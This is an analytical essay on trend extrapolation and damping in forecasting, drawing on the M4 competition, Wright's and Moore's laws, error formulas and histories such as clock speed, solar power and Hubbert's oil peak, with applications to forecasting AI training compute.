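*The M4 Competition*, the organizers' report, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of other methods. The organizers' benchmark averaged forecasts from the damped trend, Holt's method and simple smoothing, which projects no trend.

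Castle and colleagues entered M4, and the first principle they draw from it is to "dampen trends/growth rates". Their method already damped growth, but its annual forecasts did worse than they had hoped. After the contest, they added a forecast that halves the average historical growth rate, and their annual error fell from 13.9% to 13.5%. The added forecast alone had an error of 13.6%.

This result is weaker support for halving AI growth rates than it looks, because the series behind it are very different from those in AI. To imitate the annual M4 series, Castle and colleagues simulated growth averaging about 3% a year, with random yearly swings typically at least twice that size. Halving 3% growth lowers a six-year forecast by only 8%, so a forecaster who does it wrongly makes a small error. For a quantity growing fivefold a year, halving the growth rate on a logarithmic scale lowers the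 six-year forecast from 15,625-fold to 125-fold, which is too low by a factor of 125 if the trend in fact continues.

The simulations also suggest that the halving rule suits noisy growth best. With high noise, its error was 18.7%, almost the same as the 18.5% for the researchers' combined method. With low noise, the errors were 10.6% and 9.2%, respectively.

The next contest, described in *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), adds little on this question. It covered retail sales, and many of its series contained frequent zeros.

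### Newer forecasting models

Developers now train large neural networks on huge collections of time series and use them to forecast new ones. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherifa, 2026) tested one such family, Chronos, on 36 real series against older methods, including an undamped trend method similar to Holt's that also handles seasonal patterns.

Cherifa measured errors relative to those of a simple seasonal forecast on the past data. Overall, the main Chronos model had an error of 1.19, against 1.66 for the undamped method. The errors were 0.98 and 1.67 on the half of the series with weaker trends, and 1.39 and 1.64 on the half with stronger trends, where the difference was not statistically significant.

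To find out why, Cherifa generated artificial series with known trends. Chronos projected 80% of the true slope when growth was linear and 36% when it was exponential, while the undamped method projected 98% of the exponential slope. Chronos in effect reduced trends, which helped on series with little trend to continue. The AI series that forecasters extrapolate mostly have strong trends, and on such series the reduction brought no clear benefit.

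*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3 on growth toward a ceiling, among other series. The tests used S-shaped curves with added noise, and the hidden values came after the point where growth begins to slow. With 48 visible observations, a no-change forecast over the next 12 steps had 5.65 times the error of the best method. Automatic smoothing, which could choose a damped or an undamped trend, had about 2.1 times the error of the best method. Ignoring the trend led to large errors even when the series was already approaching its ceiling, because it still had some way to rise.

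After a curve had flattened at its ceiling, the three new models that Ebrahim and colleagues tested forecast a decline at 25 to 48 steps ahead, although the true level stayed flat. Newer methods have not made the older competition results obsolete. On 1,000 monthly M4 series, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the entries that ranked fifth to seventh in 2018.

### Damping compared with causal rules

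The table shows the median percentage errors from Gardner's 1999 comparison of the damped trend with rule-based forecasting. The errors cover 90 of the annual series from the first competition and are averages across three groups of series.

| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| Equal-weight average of methods | 6.9 | 21.3 |
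| No change | 5.8 | 26.0 |

The rule-based system and the damped trend were about equally accurate one year ahead, but the rule-based system was better overall at six years. In the last of the three groups, which had 36 mostly well-behaved series, the damped trend had the lower six-year error, at 12.8% against 14.2%. Gardner didn't have the rule-based errors for individual series, so he could not test whether any of the differences were significant.

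Causal information may explain part of the rule-based system's six-year lead over the damped trend, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to isolate its contribution here. In Armstrong and Collopy's own test, causal information reduced the error by less than two percentage points.

The damped trend did worst on series that changed direction or speed during the hidden years. One series fell 10% over its last six visible years and then grew 250%. The method projected a further decline because the past values gave no reason to expect anything else. Someone who knew what the series measured and why it had fallen might have done better.

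### *φ* as the chance that a trend survives

For 25 years, the case for damping was mostly that it worked. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, supplied a theory in which *φ* measures how persistent a trend is. The slope follows a simple random process:

*b*ₜ = *A*ₜ × *b*ₜ₋₁ + noise

Here *A*ₜ is 1 with probability *φ* and 0 otherwise, so in each period the old slope either survives, apart from the noise, or disappears. The chance that it survives *h* periods is *φ*ʰ, so the expected slope *h* periods ahead is *φ*ʰ × *b*ₜ. Adding up these expected slopes gives the damped forecast and explains its limit, because *φ* / (1 − *φ*) is the average number of further periods a slope survives. This average is nine periods for *φ* = 0.9 and four for *φ* = 0.8.

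The smooth curve of a damped forecast is therefore an average of paths that stop growing abruptly at different times. In the example of 2.5-fold annual growth with *φ* = 0.9, and ignoring noise, growth has a 59% chance of continuing for all five years and producing a 98-fold increase. Otherwise it stops earlier, and the total is between no increase and 39-fold. The geometric average of these outcomes is 29-fold, but none of the paths ends there. If this model is right, a forecaster who wants the most likely outcome should choose 98-fold, even while expecting the trend to break eventually.

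The model also describes a harsher break than most people expect in AI, because expected growth is zero once a slope disappears. If growth is more likely to slow from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold than to stop, damping toward zero growth will eventually give forecasts that are too low.

Real series fit the theory in several ways. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) applied the damped trend to all the M3 series and recorded the fitted parameter values. Some values reduce the method to a simpler one, such as one whose initial slope fades and is never updated. Gardner and McKenzie set the starting values in two ways, using either the first five observations or the entire visible history.

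| What the software chose | All series, first five | Annual series, first five | All series, entire history | Annual series, entire history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full damped trend | 43% | 26% | 28% | 12% |
| Simpler method with damping | 41% | 45% | 42% | 45% |
| Trend without damping | 15% | 29% | 30% | 43% |
| No trend | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 0% |

The full damped trend was chosen for only 43% of the series, or 28% with the other starting values. Most series still got some form of damping, and almost none got a forecast without a trend. The results therefore favor weakening trends much more than ignoring them.

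A short history determines the damping parameter *φ* poorly. Changing the starting values raised the share of annual series with no damping from 29% to 43%, yet the average forecast error across all the series rose only from 13.5% to 13.8%. Two forecasters could therefore reasonably fit the same series, disagree about whether its trend should fade, and have similar records of accuracy. Their disagreement hardly matters for a quantity growing 3% a year, but it can dominate the forecast for one growing 2.5-fold a year.

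### Limits that past data do not reveal

The competition series came mostly from business, economics and demography, and many were short. The shortest annual series in M4 had 13 visible values. Castle and colleagues found that growth rates in M4 were mostly stable apart from occasional large shocks. A discount that works well across such series reflects how often their trends failed, and trends in computing may fail more or less often.

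The M4 organizers hid the names and dates of the series, so competitors could not use what they knew about causes. The results therefore cannot show whether someone who knew about a coming shortage would have improved on a damped trend.

A more basic problem is that software chooses *φ* from past data alone. If a series has grown exactly 2.5-fold every year, an undamped trend on its logarithm would have predicted every past value perfectly, so the software will choose *φ* = 1 and forecast the same growth forever. It will do so whether the quantity can keep growing for decades or will exhaust a fixed resource next year, because the past values are the same in both cases. The estimated damping reflects irregularity in past growth, which may be unrelated to future limits.

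Ebrahim and colleagues designed their simulations around a similar problem. In their series with a sudden jump, they put the jump before the start of the forecasts because no method could forecast a later one. Their S-shaped curves had also begun to slow by then.

A forecaster can still set *φ* by judgment, using McKenzie and Gardner's interpretation. For an annual series, a *φ* of 0.9 implies a 10% chance each year that growth will stop, and 0.8 implies a 20% chance. The competition results are little help in choosing between these values, or in deciding whether to damp the trend, for a quantity that has grown steadily at 2.5-fold a year.

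## Statistical tests on many technologies at once

Forecasters have also tested extrapolation on technology costs, which can fall far faster than ordinary economic series grow. These tests measure how well a forecaster would have done by continuing each trend through whatever shortages, recessions and regulations occurred, without singling out any opposing cause.

### Moore's law and Wright's law as forecasting rules

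Moore's law is best known as the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name for a more general rule, that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It ties cost to cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made, and predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles. With *t* for time, *x* for cumulative production and *B*, *m* and *w* for constants, the two rules are:

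Moore: cost = *B* × e⁻ᵐᵗ

Wright: cost = *B* × *x*⁻ʷ

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these rules and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and many chemicals, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For every possible starting year, they fitted each rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. They dropped one rule, which combined time and production, because it forecast badly despite fitting the past well. The other five produced 37,745 forecasts in total to compare with actual costs.

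Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For all five rules, the square root of the logarithmic error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year, so a typical forecast was off by about 9% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 2.8 after twenty. The choice of rule mattered little, since differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules.

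### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + shock

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, and the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, the technology's yearly volatility. Each shock changes the cost permanently, so the forecast starts from the latest value rather than from a line fitted through the whole history, and adds the average past change for each year ahead.

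Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and over *τ* years their variance adds up to *K*²*τ*. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only *m* past changes. That estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the mistake repeats every year, which multiplies its variance by *τ*². If the shocks are independent, the total is

error variance ≈ *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With *K* = 0.1, a five-year forecast and ten past changes, the variance is 0.01 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.075, and its square root is 0.27. Since the errors are in natural logarithms, the typical error is a factor of e⁰·²⁷, or about 1.3. The actual cost could easily be 30% above the forecast or a quarter below it.

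Shocks to real technologies are correlated from one year to the next. A year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another, partly because yearly figures average changes over time. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a fraction *θ* of each shock into the next year. Correlated shocks cancel out less, so they push future costs further from the trend and make the past slope a poorer guide. For long forecasts based on long histories, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, approximate the effect by multiplying the variance by (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²). Farmer and Lafond's preferred *θ* of 0.63 nearly doubles the variance.

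The table applies their fuller formula to the same example, with *K* = 0.1 and *m* = 10.

| Years ahead | Future shocks (*τ*) | Slope error (*τ*²/*m*) | Typical error factor, independent shocks | Typical error factor, *θ* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, uncertainty about the slope matters more than anything that happens later.

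Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But when shocks were assumed to be independent, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, whereas averaging the estimates from individual series gives only about 0.25. So the test supports the formula's prediction of how errors grow over time better than its prediction of their overall size.

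Farmer and Lafond also found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but up to 11 years ahead they could not distinguish this bias from chance. Their forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they could reasonably test, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. Neither result gives much support to the heavy damping that worked on noisy business data, although they did not report testing a damped trend. The second result is also a reason to be wary of fitting only the latest, fastest stretch of an AI trend.

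### What happens when production stops growing

Moore's and Wright's laws give very different answers about a halt in investment. Suppose manufacturers have made 100 units of something, 50 of them in the past year, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. If output has been doubling every year, so has the cumulative total, and both laws fit the past equally well. Three years later, the forecasts are:

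| Production from now on | Cumulative production | Fall in cost, Wright's law | Fall in cost, Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 800 | 49% | 49% |
| Stays at 50 units a year | 250 | 26% | 49% |
| Stops | 100 | 0% | 49% |

Under Wright's law, even flat production roughly halves the fall in cost.

The historical tests can't settle whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right here. Lafond and colleagues compared the two on 51 technologies and gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the actual future production. It still did only slightly better, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Their forecasts were similar because cumulative production grew almost exponentially with time in most of the data. Adding up yearly output smooths out its ups and downs, so the total rises steadily. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their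 database has too few cases of non-exponential production growth to tell the laws apart. Someone who expects AI investment to stall would need evidence from such cases.

Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law far better than a time trend, but also work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved greatly with hardly any production. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because production can rise when falling prices attract buyers.

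World War II offers a way around this, because military needs, more than prices, determined how many weapons the United States made. Production also rose steeply and then fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses 152 monthly series on labor productivity, cost data on more than 500 military products and indices of contract prices. In one series, monthly output of a Ford armored car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labor needed per car kept falling as the total built rose. Across the data, production experience and a time trend independent of it each accounted for about half of the fall in costs.

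If that split held in the example above, cost would still fall by about 28% in the three years after production stopped, rather than by 49% or not at all. But I wouldn't treat half as a constant, since the effect of experience varied greatly from product to product.

The time trend also reflects knowledge from other industries and general economic improvement, which continued through the war. A collapse in AI investment would probably cut research as well as production, so less of the progress might continue.

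### Adding limits to a trend

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, show how a forecaster can include an expected slowdown without adjusting the cost trend by hand. They specify how much solar power, wind power and battery storage the world will install each year, then use Wright's law to calculate a range of costs. In all their scenarios installation eventually slows, and the fall in cost slows with it. The opposing force affects the cost forecast only through production, so its effect is no larger than the past relationship between production and cost implies.

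Many energy models capped how fast solar power could spread and set floors below which its cost could not fall. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. On average, the projections had costs falling 2.6% a year, and none had them falling as fast as 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of about 23%, compared with about 80% at the actual rate. Continuing the long-run decline of roughly 10% a year would have given a fall of 65%, which is still too small but much closer. Costs also repeatedly fell below the assumed floors.

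Reasoning from limits failed badly here, but solar power is famous because it did so well, and the modelers did not intend their projections as forecasts. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Fitting an S-shaped curve is another way to allow for limits. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) examined several such models and warned that overfitting, selective data and ad hoc assumptions had led to unreliable conclusions in energy forecasting. S-shaped curves need to be tested on unseen data just as straight lines do.

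### Which technologies get into the data

All these tests oversample technologies that kept improving. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which few failed products have. Much of the data came from published studies of experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for something that never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues concede that their data probably have a "strong sample bias". According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

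Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further, from 66 technologies to 53, by removing those whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They judged this from each complete series, which a forecaster partway through could not have seen. AI trends are already steep, so the relevant comparison is with technologies that were improving quickly at the time of the forecast, including any that then stopped, rather than with the majority that never improve. The selection may have removed some technologies that improved quickly and then stopped.

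The sample is also fairly narrow. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of their raw materials. Milk production in the United States, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. However, Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally left the results qualitatively unchanged.

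### Using the baseline for AI

An AI forecaster can use the error formula to put a range around a trend before considering any particular obstacle. The range already accounts for ordinary obstacles, because the technologies in the sample faced plenty of them. A power shortage therefore justifies a lower forecast only if it is likely to slow progress more than the setbacks that improving technologies usually face.

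Suppose the forecaster has six yearly changes in training compute, from 2020 to 2026, and wants a forecast for 2030. The trend of fivefold yearly growth implies a 625-fold increase. If *K* is 0.3, between Farmer and Lafond's values for transistors and memory chips, and the shocks are correlated as before, the typical error is a factor of about 2.7, which gives a range from about 230-fold to 1,700-fold. Threefold yearly growth would produce an 81-fold increase, about two standard deviations below the trend, so the forecaster would need a fairly strong argument to make it the central forecast.

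The result depends heavily on *K*, however, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. Extending their fitted line to fivefold annual growth gives a *K* of about 1.2 and a typical error factor of more than 50, which would make the forecast nearly useless. Fivefold growth is far outside their data, though. Only five of the 53 technologies had costs falling by more than about 11% a year, and the fastest, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year. Estimating *K* from the AI series itself is better, even though that series has only six changes.

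The tests covered costs, but training compute is a quantity. Farmer and Lafond suspected from exploratory work that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They noted that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based on past production would have been far too optimistic. The test results therefore apply more directly to the price of a fixed level of AI performance than to the growth of compute, which most of the expected obstacles would affect.

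## Technology trends that broke and trends that outlasted predicted limits

Tests on many technologies average over all kinds of setbacks, so they can't show what happens after experts name a particular cause that should stop a trend. The table compares six individual histories where this can be seen.

| Series | Earlier trend | Opposing cause | When experts named it | What happened | What took over |
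|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Up about 100-fold a decade | Heat | 1999 | Nearly stopped in 2004 | More processors per chip |
| Airliner cruising speed | Tripled in 20 years | Drag, fuel, noise, weak demand | Early jet age | Flat since the 1960s | Bigger, cheaper-to-run aircraft |
| Nuclear construction cost | Falling in the early US industry | Regulation, design changes, lost experience | 1970s | Rose steeply in the US, less in France | Other power plants |
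| Transistors per chip | Doubling every 1.5 to 2 years | Limits on shrinking | Repeatedly | Kept growing, somewhat more slowly | New materials and transistor shapes |
| Solar capacity | Up about 40% a year | High cost, reliance on subsidies | 2000s | Kept growing rapidly | Nothing needed to |
| US oil output | Up about 4% a year | Depletion | 1956 | Peaked in 1970, passed that peak in 2018 | Shale oil |

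These six cases are famous, and they were chosen to include three trends that broke and three that outlasted predicted limits, so they cannot show how often trends break. They are more useful for seeing how a well-known cause ends a trend or fails to end it.

### Clock speed and the heat limit

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel's 8088 chip ran at 5 MHz in 1979, and by 2004 the company's fastest PC chip ran at 3.8 GHz, more than 750 times as fast (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*). Growth averaged 30% a year but was faster toward the end. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports growth of about 100-fold a decade before 2004, or 58% a year.

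For decades, chips could speed up without running much hotter because of a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor *κ*, typically about 1.4 per generation. Then *κ*² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch *κ* times as fast. The energy per switch depends on capacitance, which falls by a factor of *κ*, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by *κ*². Power per unit area therefore changes by a factor of

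*κ*² × *κ* × 1/*κ*³ = 1

Each generation brought twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock for the same heat. This is Dennard scaling.

It failed because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which designers had to lower along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. Even when it is off, a transistor leaks a little current, and the National Research Council explains that this leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1-volt drop in the threshold. At the old thresholds of around 0.8 volts, leakage didn't matter. By the 90-nanometer generation, which Intel was selling in 2004, it was adding to the power use of the whole chip, and voltages nearly stopped falling. With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of *κ*, so power per unit area changes by

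*κ*² × *κ* × 1/*κ* = *κ*² ≈ 2

Raising clock speeds at the earlier rate would have doubled the heat per square millimeter with each generation. The hottest processors were already near 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove.

Clock speeds had been doubling each generation, though Dennard scaling provides only a 40% increase. Designers got the rest by splitting the processor's work into shorter steps, but this source of growth was also running out. In the late 1980s, a clock cycle lasted about as long as it takes a standard logic gate to switch 60 to 90 times. By 2003–2004, it lasted only 12 to 25 switches. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives 14 to 16 as the practical minimum for the core of a processor.

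Experts predicted the heat problem. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999), Shekhar Borkar, who directed circuit research at Intel, extended the trends in clock frequency, voltage, capacitance and chip size together. On those trends, a processor that used 100 watts in 1999 would have needed about 2,000 watts by 2010. Borkar correctly concluded that power would become the main limit on performance. His calculation showed that the trends could not all continue, but not which one would end. He recommended limiting chip size and continuing to lower the voltage, but voltages stopped falling and clock frequencies stopped rising.

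The industry's official roadmap for 2001, which Kahng helped write, also stated that clock speeds could no longer double with every generation. It cut the expected growth from a doubling every two years to one about every three, but still listed 4.0 GHz for 2004, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. These figures were partly targets for suppliers, and Kahng's slides mention the tension between "requirement" and "prediction". As forecasts, they were far too high. The fastest PC processor listed in PC Gamer's *New rumour claims with '100%' confidence that AMD's next-gen Zen 6 desktop* is a 2024 Intel chip that reaches 6.2 GHz, less than a quarter of the roadmap's figure for 2016.

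Shortly before the break, Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory. The article's optimism was reasonable, because engineers had just shrunk a crucial part of the transistor to 90 nanometers, when the roadmap of two years earlier had projected 140. Recent forecasts of a slowdown had also been wrong, although the next one turned out to be correct.

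Intel abandoned its Tejas processor in 2004, apparently over power consumption and manufacturing problems, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. The Register (2004) reported that in October Intel also canceled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and stayed at 3.8 GHz. The clock-speed trend broke abruptly, five years after Borkar's warning. The National Research Council expected clock speeds to no more than double per decade from then on.

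Chip makers began putting several slower processors, or cores, on each chip. This saves power because a single processor's power use rises faster than its speed. Excluding manufacturing improvements, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as Intel's earlier i486 but used 23 times as much power. Several simple cores can do more work than one fast core while producing the same heat, if the software can divide the work among them.

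### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The cruising speed of propeller airliners rose from about 100 to 300 knots over 20 years, according to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. By the end of the 1950s, jets cruised at about 450 knots. Four decades later, most jet airliners cruised at about 500 knots.

The MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* even describes a small decline, from 525 knots for the Boeing 707 to between 480 and 510 knots for airliners in 2009. The two sources may differ because one gives typical speeds and the other specified speeds, but both show little change over several decades.

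One aircraft, Concorde, did follow the old trend. If speeds had kept tripling every 20 years from 450 knots in 1960, they would have reached about 1,080 knots in 1976. Concorde entered service that year at just over twice the speed of sound, or about 1,150 knots. Extending the trend would have given almost exactly the right speed for the fastest airliner, but too high a speed for nearly every other one.

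High speed is physically possible for airliners but expensive. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form over the wing and drag rises steeply, so an airliner burns much more fuel per passenger. Mark Drela, an MIT aeronautics professor, considers fuel economy the main reason airliners haven't sped up. Newer engines strengthened the effect because they save fuel by pushing more air more slowly through a big front fan, and they work best at lower speeds. Airlines preferred the savings, and Concorde served a small luxury market until 2003.

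Noise closed off many of the routes that might have widened that market. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a loud boom along its path, so many countries banned supersonic flights over their land. The United States did so in 1973, after surveys found public concern about the noise, according to Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*. In June 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, reports that the White House wants the standard finalized by mid-2027. The change would remove a legal limit that has lasted half a century, but it wouldn't make supersonic flight cheap.

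Engineers knew about these obstacles early on. Romberg, of the Boeing Airplane Company, wrote only 30 years after the era of wood-and-fabric aircraft. He correctly listed economics and sonic booms among the main factors in the development of supersonic airliners, but gave them too little weight and expected such aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic.

Aircraft kept improving by other measures. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measure an aircraft's productivity as its speed multiplied by its number of seats. This rose enough for the operating cost per passenger-mile to fall with each successive aircraft development. Bigger aircraft could substitute for faster ones in making travel cheaper, but not in shortening the trip.

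### Nuclear power and the cost of delay

A decline in a technology's cost can also reverse. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled costs for 349 reactors in several countries. Early US reactors became cheaper as the industry grew, before costs rose. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses these data to describe an inflation-adjusted rise from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive later plants. Construction took 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s, but routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. French costs also rose, but more modestly.

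Researchers agree on many of the causes but disagree about their importance. Regulators added safety requirements, sometimes during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. Utilities and manufacturers kept changing and enlarging their designs, so experience from one plant carried over poorly to the next. When orders dwindled, skilled workers and suppliers left the industry. France had a single state-owned utility and fairly standard designs, which probably helped, but later French reactors still cost more than earlier ones.

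The main dispute is whether rising costs are inherent in nuclear technology. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus blames the dramatic increase on circumstances in the United States. About a third of the US fleet was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and those plants had severe delays and cost increases. Earlier studies had covered only about a quarter of the world's reactors, mostly from the United States and France. Lovering and colleagues used a larger sample and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

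*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that these figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and that the data are selective and ignore problems with the French numbers. The omission of interest matters because delay was such a large part of the trouble. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $4,000 per kilowatt, spread evenly over the construction period, and the builder pays 8% interest. With interest, the total is about $4,700 per kilowatt if construction takes five years and $7,200 if it takes fifteen.

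Since 1990, China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median, which supports the view that steep cost increases aren't inevitable. But independently verified cost figures for these countries are largely missing, so the stronger claim that costs have no underlying tendency to rise remains uncertain. The dispute matters most to forecasters who apply one country's trend to another. A US forecaster who expected the early decline in costs to continue would have been badly wrong under either explanation.

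Analysts had noticed rising reactor costs by the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident made the problem worse, but a forecaster could have seen part of the problem earlier in construction times. After US utilities stopped ordering reactors, they met demand for electricity with other kinds of power plant.

### The repeated end of Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip faced some of the same physical problems as clock speed but kept growing. The National Research Council reported in 2011 that the count had been doubling every 1.5 to 2 years. When Intel canceled its 4 GHz chip, The Economist (2004) observed that people had announced the death of Moore's law many times. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, expected the law to hold for at least another 10 to 15 years.

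Efforts to shrink transistors faced serious obstacles. The 2001 roadmap used the term "red brick" for a technical requirement that nobody knew how to meet, and its later years were full of them. But it also listed candidate solutions, including better insulating materials and transistors that stand up from the chip's surface like fins, and manufacturers eventually adopted both. "No known solution" meant that nobody had yet made one work in a factory, which is a much weaker obstacle than a law of physics.

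In 2002, Intel was preparing a chip with 221 million transistors, which Markoff described as by far the largest microprocessor ever designed. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon that work as one chip. If both pieces are counted, the number of transistors doubled every 2.2 years. Joining two pieces is a substitute for fitting more transistors onto one, and counting only one piece gives a doubling every 2.5 years. The comparison is rough because the chips do different jobs, but it suggests that growth slowed somewhat but continued for two decades.

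Heat limited clock speed more than transistor count because designers can add transistors without making them all switch faster. Leakage took away most of the gain in clock speed, but designers could still add cores and memory to the chip.

### Solar power and the official scenarios

Solar power cost far more than power from coal or gas in the 2000s, and its growth relied on subsidies. In 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. That implied growth of 12% a year, down from roughly 40% over the preceding decade. Capacity instead kept growing by about 40% a year and passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. For years afterward, the agency's main scenarios still projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept rising.

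The scenario assumed that governments would add no new policies, so it was not quite a forecast, though many readers used it as one. Like the solar cost projections that Way and colleagues reviewed, it also wrongly treated high cost as a stable obstacle. High cost was a real reason for solar power to grow slowly, but growth was reducing the cost, as Wright's law predicts, so each round of subsidized installation made the next one less dependent on subsidies.

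Heat had the opposite relationship with clock speed, because each increase in speed brought the limit closer. Forecasters have reason to check any opposing cause for this difference. If growth weakens the cause, a forecast that holds it fixed will be too low. If growth strengthens it, the trend can look steady until shortly before it breaks.

### Hubbert's peak and the second peak

Oil depletion seems to be a clear case of an obstacle that growth makes worse. In 1956, Shell geophysicist M. King Hubbert forecast US oil output by drawing a bell-shaped curve whose area equaled all the oil that companies could ever extract. He predicted that output would peak around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the predicted peak by only about five years because output would be so high by then.

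Output had grown by about 4% a year over the previous decade, and it kept rising until 1970, when it peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day, according to official US figures. It then declined for decades, apart from a partial recovery when Alaskan oil arrived, and was down to about 5 million in 2008. Hubbert had identified the cause 14 years before the peak and, with the larger estimate, predicted the right date, which made his warning the most precise among the six cases.

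Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale that had not been worth drilling. US output more than doubled in ten years, passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The country has now produced well over the 200 billion barrels in Hubbert's larger estimate. Although the amount of oil in the ground is fixed, the amount companies can profitably extract depends on technology and price.

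Hubbert's forecast was excellent for about 40 years and then failed. The later shale boom was irrelevant to a ten-year forecast made in 1965, because a substitute that arrives four decades after a trend reaches its limit comes too late to keep the trend from breaking.

### What past data could and could not reveal

Clock speed and transistor counts are the most similar pair among the six. Both came from the same industry and had grown exponentially for decades, and well-informed experts had warned about both. The table compares the actual outcomes with what simple extrapolation methods would have forecast. The trend forecasts use growth of 100-fold a decade for clock speed and a doubling every two years for transistor counts. The damped version reduces the logarithmic growth rate by 10% each year.

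| Forecast | Clock speed, 2004–2024 | Transistors on one piece of silicon, 2002–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1-fold | 1-fold |
| Damped trend, *φ* = 0.9 | 38-fold | 17-fold |
| Undamped trend | 10,000-fold | 2,000-fold |
| Actual | 1.6-fold | About 470-fold |

The no-change forecast was by far the most accurate for clock speed and by far the least accurate for transistors. The damped trend was wrong by a factor of more than 20 for both, too high for clock speed and too low for transistors. No fixed discount on trends would have worked well for both series, and a forecaster could not have told from the two growth curves which one needed the discount.

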